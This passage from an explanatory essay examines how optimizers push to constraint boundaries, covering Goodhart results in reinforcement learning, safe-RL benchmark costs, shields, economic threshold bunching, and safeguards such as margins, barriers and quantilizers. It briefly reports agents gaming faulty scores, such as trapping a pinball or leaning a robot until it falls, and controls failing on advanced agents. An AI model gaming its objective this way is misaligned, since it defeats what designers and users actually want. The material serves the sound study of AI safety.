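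Leaving one attribute without a floor does more harm. If the designers set a floor of 3 for diversity but none for well-being, the optimizer meets the diversity floor but reduces well-being to 0, and the total is 16.5.

### Steepest ascent along a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward may differ from the true reward in any way, not only by omitting something, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They follow an agent through the polytope of occupancy measures, on which every reward is a linear function, as it always moves in the direction that increases its own reward fastest.

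In the interior of the polytope, the agent moves straight in the direction of its own reward. If the angle between its own reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises its own reward, which may lower the true reward.

A triangle of permitted actions, with x and y at least 0 and x + 2y ≤ 6, is enough to show the change in direction. The true reward is y, but the agent maximizes x + y, starting from x = 1 and y = 1.

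| | x | y | Agent's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reaching the sloping edge | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| End of the edge | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The agent raises x and y together until it reaches the edge. Along the edge, it must give up one unit of y for every two units of x it gains, and it does so until no y is left.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. For each world they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best policy for that proxy. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

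That figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the rewards were drawn. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so it is not an estimate for real systems. It indicates that the effect is common enough to occur without anyone deliberately constructing an example, though it did not occur in most of the cases.

The polytope's boundary marks what the environment makes possible, not what a designer permits, so the experiment does not test permitted sets. But a limit on expected cost cuts the polytope and gives it a new flat face, where the same geometry applies. In the triangle, a designer who adds the limit x ≤ 3 stops the agent at x = 3 and y = 1.5, which preserves most of the true reward. But if the sloping edge is itself a limit set by the designer, that limit makes the agent stop raising both quantities and start trading one for the other.

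Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In their experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Objectives that omit nothing

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can remain even when the objective includes every attribute people value. The paper considers objectives that rise with each of these attributes but weigh them differently. The agent ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper's theorem implies that for any point on the frontier, however little people value it, some objective of this kind leads the agent there or to a point at least as bad.

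In the recommendation example, the worst point on the frontier has 10 units of revenue and nothing else. An objective that gives revenue a weight of 100 and each of the other three attributes a weight of 1 leads to a total of about 10.3, less than the 14.1 from the objective that ignores diversity and well-being.

Floors limit this damage too. If the designers set a floor of 3 under all four attributes, the lowest total on the frontier is 17.5, with 8.54 of one attribute and 3 of each of the others. Optimizing any objective that rises with the attributes it includes therefore yields a total of at least 17.5, whatever its weights.

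Cross and colleagues also consider an agent whose values agree with people's almost everywhere. Two trains approach a junction, and the agent sets two switches. People rate the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong rating would be enough to cause a crash. They prove that in a world with continuous states, for any test that tolerates some disagreement, however small, such an objective exists that passes it. The objective can agree closely with people's values except for a narrow spike at the worst state.

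These results show that a bad objective can pass the test, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the objective they construct is not a natural one. A limit can also help where the objective fails. For example, a rule that the two trains must never both turn removes the crash from the agent's options, however highly the agent rates it. But someone must know in advance which states to forbid, which is easy with four settings and hard with a million.

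In a related result, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which pursuing almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes ends in catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Avoiding this through the objective alone would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software is unlikely to do much harm by acting at random, because it would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted.

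The conclusion depends on a gap they build into their definition of catastrophe. The world has to be reasonably good when nobody optimizes it, and close to worthless when a capable agent optimizes an arbitrary objective. They also prove that, where this gap exists, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The recommendation system behaves similarly. If it raises revenue and quality together and lowers the other two together, the total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, so a weaker optimizer that stopped halfway would do better than a stronger one.

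### When optimization does no such harm

The operator who sells at a fixed price keeps the lake at its lower limit and releases 2 units every day, so the river flows steadily. The operator who follows prices keeps the lake well inside both limits but kills the fish. How close the lake is to its limits therefore doesn't show whether something the limits leave out is being harmed.

If lowering something that the constraints leave out frees nothing the agent can use, the second step of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof fails, and the agent has no reason to lower it. The agent may even have a reason to protect it. For example, a dairy farmer who cares only about milk still looks after the cows' health, but only to the extent that this yields more milk.

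The fourth step, in which the new state scores higher, fails if the agent has no use for more resources. Suppose the recommendation system aims for exactly 5 units each of revenue and quality. It has to lower diversity and well-being from 7 to 5 to free the resources. It gains nothing by lowering them further, although its objective doesn't prevent that.

Designers can also hold the omitted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent cannot change them, and its objective weights the remaining attributes as people would with the omitted ones fixed, every gain for the agent is an equal gain for people. If the recommendation system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 5 each of diversity and well-being, it can raise the total from 12 to 20 without changing diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding the omitted attributes constant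 difficult in practice, because designers would have to protect a large and partly unknown set of them.

The most general safeguard is a permitted set in which every state is acceptable. No second objective can then produce an unacceptable result, however hard the agent optimizes. Designers still have to know what to protect and how much of it is enough, which is part of the difficulty of stating what they want. In the river example, the regulator could require each day's release to be between 1.5 and 2.5 units. The operator who follows prices would alternate between those two amounts, and the fish would survive if they can tolerate both.

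## Evidence from trained agents, firms and workplaces

The reservoir's operators choose the exact optimum for their objectives because the example assumes they do. Real learning algorithms search imperfectly, and real managers often don't know precisely where the limit is, so where they end up has to be measured.

### Two measurements

The two measurements are distance, which is how far the behaviour is from the limit, and response, which is whether the behaviour changes when someone loosens the limit. The example of four reservoir operators shows why both are necessary.

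| | Moves when the lower mark drops | Stays when the lower mark drops |
|---|---|---|
| At the mark | the early seller | the inert operator, after drifting down to it |
| Above the mark | an operator who always keeps half a unit in reserve | the owner who wants the level at 6 |

The claim that optimizers push to the boundary predicts behaviour like the early seller's. An observer needs to measure both distance and response to identify this behaviour, because the seller looks like the inert operator on distance alone and like the operator who keeps a reserve on response alone.

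Few studies directly measure how far behaviour is from the boundary. In safe reinforcement learning, Fan and colleagues believe they are the first to report this distance as a result in its own right. Most other studies give both an agent's final cost and the limit, so the distance can be calculated.

### The boundary-seeking experiment

Fan and colleagues tested their training method on SafetyPointGoal1, a simulated task in which a robot earns reward by reaching goals and must keep its contact with hazards within a limit. One part of each training step raises reward without changing hazard contact. The other part moves hazard contact towards the limit, from above or below, with a force proportional to the gap.

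They compared it with two existing methods. CRPO takes a step that improves reward whenever the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step that reduces cost otherwise. ESPO combines the two gradients according to how far they agree. The new method kept its cost near the limit and earned the most reward, while CRPO and ESPO both settled well below it. Fan and colleagues say that standard gradient methods often also settle well below the limit.

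The agent's closeness to the limit is weak evidence about optimizers in general, because the designers built it in. The second part of each step raises cost whenever the agent is below the limit, even if the extra cost earns no reward. The higher reward is more informative, because it suggests that the other two methods lost some reward by leaving slack. But this is a single task, and Fan and colleagues warn against inferring a general ranking from it.

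### Final costs on a standard benchmark

SafetyPointGoal1 belongs to Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks with a standard cost limit of 25 per episode. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the final costs of seven existing methods on 22 of these tasks, averaged over five training runs. The table below summarizes these costs.

| Method | Median final cost | Tasks within 4 of the limit | Tasks above the limit |
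|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 17 | 10 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 26 | 8 | 13 |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 25 | 9 | 11 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 30 | 3 | 16 |
| TD3 with PID multiplier | 24 | 10 | 9 |
| PPO-Sauté | 19 | 5 | 6 |
| PPO with early termination | 14 | 6 | 5 |

The first five methods adjust a multiplier during training, and their median costs lie between 24 and 30. PPO-Lagrangian is the clearest case, with a median of 24.6 before rounding. At least for methods that learn a multiplier, a typical final cost is close to the limit and about as likely to be above it as below, just as the operator who aimed exactly at the lower mark breached it half the time. These results don't support the view that standard methods usually settle inside the limit.

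The multiplier helps to explain this. When an agent is below its cost limit, the multiplier falls. This lowers the penalty on cost but, unlike the boundary-seeking method, never rewards cost for its own sake. If costly behaviour brought no benefit in the task, the multiplier would fall to zero and the agent would stay below the limit. An agent that such a method brings to the limit has therefore usually found more reward there, or has not yet learned to avoid the hazards.

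The second possibility matters because some of these agents are poor at their tasks. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a block to a goal, PPO-Lagrangian uses nearly its whole budget, ending with a cost of 24.3, but its return (total reward) is only 1.3. The method that *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* proposes gets a return of 15.6 at a cost of 10.4.

Other recent comparisons show a similar scatter around the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) tests five methods under cost limits of 250, 333, 450 and 465. The 20 average costs range from 82% to 120% of the limit, and seven are above it. The paper's own method uses between 94% and 96% of the limit each time. On a point-navigation task in *KFCPO* (2025), the agent with the highest reward exceeded the limit with a cost of 28.05. The best agent within the limit had a cost of 21.46.

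On harder tasks, agents may exceed the limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trains three methods on a simulated racing task with a cost limit of 25. All three meet it at the easiest level. Their average costs range from 45 to 133 at the next level and from 28 to 59 at the hardest, where no agent completes a single stage of the route. These agents are outside the permitted set because they have not learned to drive, so their costs are little evidence of how they would behave if they had.

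### What happens when designers change the limit

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* also trains a conventional agent with a multiplier separately for several limits, which allows a direct test of response.

| Task | Cost at limits of 5, 15 and 25 | Return at limits of 5, 15 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 5.2, 18.1, 29.8 | 7.6, 16.0, 21.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 4.2, 17.2, 26.2 | 26.8, 27.9, 28.5 |
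| CarGoal1 | 5.6, 21.1, 19.2 | 35.5, 36.7, 36.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 3,044, 3,062, 3,074 |

On PointButton1, the agent stays close to the limit as it rises, and its return nearly triples. On PointGoal1, the agent stays just as close but its return grows by only about 6%, so even a small multiplier can be enough to bring an agent to the limit. On CarGoal1, raising the limit from 15 to 25 changes little, and the return has already levelled off. The averages are rough because each comes from only five training runs. For PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, the 95% interval is 26.2 ± 20.7.

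HalfCheetah is a running robot that incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. The agent's cost stays at about zero however much its budget allows. It may still be running just below the limit, since it earns reward by moving forward. An agent can therefore leave its budget for breaking a rule unused and still act at the edge of what the rule permits.

Using the budget also adds very little return on this task. As the new method's budget rises from 0 to 25, its cost rises from 0 to 25.3 and its return rises by less than 1%. The other method uses none of its budget, so when the incentive is this weak, how close an agent gets to the limit depends mostly on how its designers trained it.

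In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a newer benchmark of eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each limit on every task. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced the score by much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. Loosening the limit therefore has diminishing returns, as one would expect for a concave problem.

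### Agents that leave slack

On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level of CRAX, an agent trained without the limit of 25 still stays under it. In one, a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, and in the other, a walker crosses ground with hazard zones. The limit does not bind on these two tasks, and no method exceeds it, even during training. At the second level, the agent trained without the limit stays under it on only one task, and at the third on none. The boundary theorem requires that the best unconstrained behaviour break the limit. This condition seems to fail on the easy versions and hold on the hard ones.

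Other agents stay inside the boundary even though they could earn more reward by moving closer to it. Tomilin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms that both use a Lagrange multiplier to keep costs within a budget. On a navigation task and a running task, each with a budget of 25, SAC-Lagrangian settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the budget on both tasks and earned more reward.

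Training history also affects how much of the budget agents use. On the hardest version of the walker's task, agents trained with the limit from the start became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. Tomilin and colleagues then trained agents without the limit and imposed it only for the second half of training. These agents used more of the budget and did better. They had started outside the limit, so they had already learned what they could earn from behaviour that counts against the budget.

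These results also suggest that CRPO is less consistently cautious than it appeared on SafetyPointGoal1, where it settled well inside the limit. In CRAX, it met the limit on six of eight tasks at the easiest level, five at the second and three at the hardest. In one easy navigation run, it steered around most hazards and still reached 31 goals, against 33 for an agent that drove straight through them. An agent has little reason to approach the limit when avoiding hazards loses it so few goals.

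Sometimes the slack appears only because the observer measures distance from the wrong limit. The method introduced in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* penalizes every episode whose cost exceeds the budget and gives no credit for costs below it. Because costs vary between episodes, the average has to stay below the budget to keep high-cost episodes within it. On the 16 navigation tasks, the method's average cost lies between 5 and 17. On CarGoal1, the cost exceeds the budget of 25 in 9% of episodes, against 29% for the conventional agent with the same budget.

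The new method also earns more reward than all seven existing methods on every navigation task, but it has a better learning algorithm too, so this doesn't show that staying well inside the limit increases reward. An agent with most of the same improvements and a conventional limit on average cost earns more than the new method on 13 of the 16 tasks, though its average cost exceeds the limit of 25 on 11 of them. PointPush2 is a cleaner comparison because both agents respect the limit. The conventional agent earns 14.9 at a cost of 23.7, and the new method earns 6.3 at a cost of 10.6. On that task, at least, an agent of similar ability gives up a good deal of reward by staying further inside the limit.

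### How often shields intervene

When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe actions, the frequency of its interventions is another measure of how often the agent tries to exceed its limits. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the *intervention rate* as the share of visited states in which the agent proposes an action outside the permitted set, and treats a high rate as a sign that the shield and agent don't match.

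An agent can have a low intervention rate and still operate at the boundary, because the rate measures only how often the agent tries to cross it. Suppose the reservoir is at its lower mark and an operator proposes releasing 4 units every day. The shield cuts each release to 2, so the intervention rate is 100%. If the operator learns to propose 2 instead, the rate drops to zero, but the reservoir stays at its lower mark.

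A shield that lists the allowed actions in advance leaves no rejected proposals to count. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this type of shield in small simulated worlds, one of which contains lava. Agents trained with the shield quickly learned to reach the goal and rarely fell into the lava. An agent trained without it also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

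*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained some agents with a shield, which blocked every action with more than a 1% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and others without one. It then tested all the agents without a shield, to show what they had learned for themselves. The shielded agents earned more reward during training, but in the test they earned less and committed more violations than the others, because they had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions.

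Alshiekh and colleagues anticipated this problem when they concluded that the shield has to stay in place after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion about training with safety filters in general.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents that were told which of their actions were unsafe committed far fewer violations after the shield was removed than agents without this feedback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents had relied too heavily on the shield when it was suddenly switched off. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that gradually falls during training, so that the agent starts to receive penalties for forbidden actions while it is still learning.

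An agent may also learn to avoid triggering a shield that stays in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn competitive games with a safety filter that corrects their moves. A correction can spoil a robot's plan, so the robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. Whether agents keep triggering a shield thus depends largely on how much its interventions interfere with their goals.

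### Firms and taxpayers just below a threshold

Economists have measured how close millions of people and firms come to legal limits. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council. A firm may reach 50 if it accepts these duties, so the threshold makes growth more expensive but doesn't forbid it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50. They estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

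Some firms that report 49 employees may actually employ more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the headcounts that firms report themselves with payroll records, and found a much smaller pile-up at 49 in the payroll records. Some firms apparently adjusted the number they reported instead of the number of people they employed, which is a Goodhart effect on the constraint itself.

In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing certain thresholds raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, not just the part above the threshold. Suppose the rate is 5% for incomes up to 100,000 and 7.5% on the whole of any higher income. A person who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000. To keep as much at the higher rate, they would have to earn about 102,700, so any income in between leaves them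 with less money for more work.

Taxpayers bunched sharply below one threshold after another in the same tax schedule, which is close to observing how behaviour responds when the limit moves. The thresholds were round numbers, which people tend to report anyway, so Kleven and Waseem used other round numbers for comparison.

Yet most taxpayers with incomes just above a threshold stayed there, although they would have been better off earning less. Perhaps they did not know the rule or could not adjust their income. The pile-up just below the threshold therefore comes from the minority who notice the threshold and can respond to it.

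### Banks above their minimum capital

Unlike the firms at 49, banks hold more capital than regulators require. Capital is money from a bank's owners that funds part of its assets and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Many bankers consider it an expensive way to fund loans, so a bank that maximized profit might be expected to hold exactly the minimum.

Most banks hold considerably more capital than regulators require. In 2024, the largest banks in the euro area had core capital of about 16% of their risk-weighted assets, according to the European Central Bank, which supervises them. Requirements and supervisory guidance together came to about 11%, so the banks held a buffer of about 5 percentage points, nearly half the required amount.

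Banks that keep a buffer still respond to the limit. British regulators used to set a separate capital requirement for each bank and change it from time to time. Bridges, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Capital Requirements on Bank Lending*, followed these changes from 1990 to 2011. When a bank's requirement rose, the bank gradually raised its capital until it had restored its earlier buffer, and reduced its lending for a while as it did so. Like the operator who always keeps half a unit in reserve, these banks stay away from the limit but adjust when it changes.

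Gropp and Heider (2010), in *The Determinants of Bank Capital Structure*, found that regulation was only of secondary importance in determining how much capital large American and European banks held, and that banks' capital varied with much the same characteristics as that of other firms. This casts doubt on how much the requirement matters. Lenders and shareholders may demand more capital than regulators do, in which case a bank well above the regulatory minimum could still be at a limit set by investors. The two findings can be reconciled if the regulator's limit influences some banks while investors' demands are the main influence on others, but neither study establishes how common each case is.

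### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Limits in workplaces are rarely as clear as a threshold of 50 employees or a capital ratio. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how work changes within such vague limits in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

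Inside this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push work away from the boundary of bankruptcy by looking for savings, and workers push it away from the boundary of excessive workload by looking for easier methods. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary of safe performance, even if nobody aims for it. If nothing opposes these pressures, work eventually crosses that boundary and an accident happens.

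This process combines the random operator's variation with an objective. People keep the variations that save money or effort, so work, unlike the random operator's lake, does not drift back into the middle.

Layers of protection can make the boundary harder to see. If a plant has three independent safeguards, neglecting one has no visible effect as long as the others work. The group responsible for each safeguard may then treat its own shortcut as harmless, although the shortcut's safety depends on what the other groups are doing. Rasmussen's examples include the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People responsible for the ship's design, the port and the schedule had each adapted to local pressures, and none of them could see how these adaptations combined.

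Rasmussen's model is much weaker evidence than the tax data. He built it from accident investigations, which cover only organizations that crossed the boundary. He did not measure how far organizations were from the boundary, and for most work nobody could say what units to use.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) came closer to testing response by comparing taxis with and without anti-lock brakes in the same Munich fleet. Better brakes enlarge a car's viability kernel, because the car can stop from states in which it would otherwise crash. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers drove less carefully. The drivers seem to have used the additional room instead of keeping it as a reserve. The study covered only one fleet, though, and people may respond differently to safety measures they don't notice.

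### What separates the cases

The penalty for a breach, uncertainty about one's own position, and the gain from using the last bit of slack account for much of the difference. A small model shows how they interact.

Suppose an agent aims to stop a distance m short of a limit and misses by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. It gains g for each unit closer it aims, pays a fixed penalty B for any breach, and never aims beyond the limit. Aiming slightly closer adds to the gain at the rate g and to the expected penalty at the rate B times the error's density at m. The best margin balances the two:

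m = σ √(2 ln(B / (gσ√(2π)))).

If B is less than gσ√(2π), no margin is worth its cost, and the agent aims at the limit itself.

| Penalty B | Error σ | Gain g | Best margin | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.76 | 6.4% |

The size of the error affects the margin most here. Cutting the error to a fifth reduces the margin to about a quarter of its original size, while cutting the penalty to a quarter reduces it only to about 70%. A severe penalty therefore does not keep an agent far from a limit if the agent knows exactly how close it is.

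That describes the French firms, because an employer can count employees without error. Stopping at 49 is as safe as stopping at 40, and each additional worker up to that point is useful. A bank, however, does not know what its losses will be next year. If it falls below its capital requirement, supervisors can stop it from paying dividends, and it may have to raise new capital when investors are least willing to provide it. A bank therefore has reason to hold a buffer above the requirement, even though the extra capital costs money.

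Methods for training agents differ mainly in how they penalize a breach. A conventional multiplier penalizes average cost and does not treat an episode just over the limit differently from one just under it. The agent therefore has no reason to keep a margin, and its average cost ends up on either side of the limit of 25. When the designers instead penalize each episode's excess, variation between episodes exposes the agent to penalties, and its average cost falls well below the limit. The size of the gain also matters. In HalfCheetah, using the whole cost budget increases reward by less than 1%, and the agent may or may not use it.

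Rasmussen's workers are also uncertain about how close they are to the boundary, but they don't keep a margin as the banks do. In the model, uncertainty produces a margin only because the agent knows the size of its error and expects a penalty for a breach. A worker who skips a check saves ten minutes immediately and usually sees nothing go wrong. Each uneventful day seems to confirm the worker's impression that both the error and the penalty are close to zero.

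## Ways of choosing that stay away from the boundary

If an agent has no reason of its own to stay away from a limit, its designers have to build in a margin. They can move the limit inward, change the objective so that it peaks inside the limit, or have the agent choose by some method other than maximizing.

### Margins

A *margin* is a deliberate gap between the limit designers enforce and the limit they believe to be dangerous. Suppose the regulator believes harm begins when the reservoir falls below level 2, and sets the lower mark at 2.5. The early seller takes the reservoir from 8 to 6, 4 and then 2.5, and keeps it there.

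This lowers the third release from 4 units of water to 3.5 and leaves every later release at 2. Over a year, the seller's total sales fall from 736 units to 735.5.

Other margins reduce the expected reward on every run. In the example of the cautious and bold policies, lowering the cost limit from 3 to 2 reduces the expected reward from 6 to 5.

The seller stops at the new mark just as it would have stopped at the old one, so the margin protects the lake only against errors smaller than the margin. If the gauge reads 0.3 too high, the true level is 2.2 and the lake is safe. If it reads 0.8 too high, the true level is 1.7, which is too low. The seller also has as much incentive to go below the new mark as it had with the old one, and the same reason to ask the regulator to lower it.

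The more actions an agent can search, the wider the margin needed to keep it from choosing unsafe actions that pass a faulty check. In the earlier example with 100 actions, ten were unsafe, each one standard deviation beyond the limit, and the maximizer picked one of them 82.5% of the time. Tightening the check by one standard deviation lowers that rate to about 21%, and tightening it by two lowers it to about 1.3%, though a tighter check also rejects more safe actions. But if the agent can compare 10,000 actions, 1,000 of them unsafe, it picks an unsafe one about 74% of the time even with the margin of two standard deviations.

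### Barrier terms

A barrier term changes the objective instead of the limit. Suppose an agent wants u to be as large as possible, but u must not exceed 1. Without a barrier it chooses u = 1. With a logarithmic barrier, it maximizes

u + μ log(1 − u),

where μ is a positive number that the designers choose. The logarithm falls without bound as u approaches 1. The slope of the whole expression is 1 − μ/(1 − u), which is zero at u = 1 − μ. The agent therefore stops short of the limit by exactly μ.

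If each unit of u is worth p to the agent instead of 1, the slack becomes μ/p.

| Value of a unit, p | Barrier weight, μ | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

More generally, the slack times the slope of the original objective equals μ. Complementary slackness requires the slack times the multiplier to be zero; with a barrier, the product is μ instead. Many optimization programs start with a barrier and shrink μ towards zero to find the constrained optimum. Designers who want to keep the agent away from the limit keep μ fixed.

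In the reservoir example, a more impatient seller leaves less slack. Suppose the barrier adds 0.05 × log(x − 2) each day, where x is the level at the end of that day. Holding the lake one unit lower for a day means selling that unit a day earlier, which is worth 1 − γ to the seller, so the lake settles 0.05/(1 − γ) above the mark at 2. This slack is 0.5 when γ = 0.9 and 0.1 when γ = 0.5.

The main objection to barriers is that the distance they keep from the limit shrinks as the agent's incentive to approach it grows. A margin of 0.5, by contrast, holds a patient and an impatient seller at the same level. Designers can predict the distance a barrier will keep only if they know how strong that incentive is.

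A barrier also changes the choices of agents that were not at the limit. The falling-price operator at level 3 releases 2.5 units without a barrier and about 2.41 with a barrier of μ = 0.1 on the water limit. In this case, revenue falls by only about 0.1%.

Barriers make an agent allow for errors it knows about. If the inflow is either 1.5 or 2.5, an operator with a barrier never aims within 0.5 of the mark, because even a small chance of reaching the mark makes the expected penalty infinite. But if the error could be of any size, as with a normal distribution, every aim has an infinite expected penalty, and the objective no longer distinguishes between them. The designers then have to cap the penalty, and a strong enough incentive can outweigh a capped penalty. Barriers also don't protect against gauge errors that the operator doesn't suspect.

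### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to maximization called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it reproduces the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution includes.

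Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. For actions in the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q. For actions below it, Q(a) = 0, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is, which makes the method attractive when the constraints leave something out.

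No other rule with this guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A rule that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break the bound if all the cost fell on that action. Limited to D(a)/q per action, an agent maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

### Dependence on the base distribution

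In the example with 100 actions, but without any check, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps the ten best actions if the base distribution gives all 100 the same probability. These are exactly the ten unsafe actions, so the quantilizer is no safer than a maximizer. If the base distribution comes from careful people who choose an unsafe action once in a thousand times, the same quantilizer chooses an unsafe action once in a hundred times. The table assumes, as before, that unsafe actions rank above all safe ones.

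| Unsafe share of the base distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A smaller q gives the agent more of the benefit of optimizing but multiplies the risk, so a quantilizer is useful only where ordinary behaviour is already much safer than it needs to be.

A satisficer may hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. The bound limits the quantilizer's probability of delegating to 1/q times the probability under the base distribution.

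In practice, designers may have only a learned model of what trusted people do. If those people never take a harmful action but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a 0.001-quantilizer might take it every time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a related method, which penalizes an agent for departing from a base policy. Cohen and colleagues show that if the base policy is a Bayesian model that predicts a trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls a sufficiently advanced agent. They thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but when they trained a language model this way, they found some evidence that it matters in practice.

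The bound also assumes that hidden harm is never negative, so that the utility estimate never underrates an action. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions each do 100 units of good that the estimate leaves out, and the other half each do 100 units of harm that it leaves out. The average hidden harm is then zero. But if the top tenth of actions by estimated utility are all harmful, the quantilizer does 100 units of hidden harm every time.

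*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the estimate can err without limit in both directions, only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose score differs from what the designer wants. In one, a hopping robot should move forward, but its score depends on how far it leans forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of people doing each task.

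By the designer's standard, the quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. On the hopping robot task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did clearly better than an agent that imitated every recording, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitating agent. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball, so it doesn't cover the hopping robot result. The experiments were small, with five training runs per method, and they support quantilizers as a replacement for maximizing a faulty score more than as an improvement on imitating people.

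### Quantilizing over many steps

Suppose earlier reservoir operators released anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 units a day, with every amount equally likely. A seller who applies a 0.1-quantilizer every day releases between 2.4 and 2.5, the top tenth of that range. The lake then loses about 0.45 units a day and falls from level 8 to about 2.15 after 13 days, almost at its lower mark.

Each release was within the operators' normal range, but the chance that an earlier operator would release at least 2.4 units on 13 days in a row is one in ten trillion. The bound of 10 applies to each day separately, so over n days the probability of a whole sequence can grow by a factor of 1/qⁿ.

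If the seller instead ranks whole 13-day plans and draws one from the top tenth, the bound of 10 covers the entire period. The lake then ends at about 6.2 on average. This is hard to do because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution and choose at random among the best 100, but a very small q would require far too many draws.

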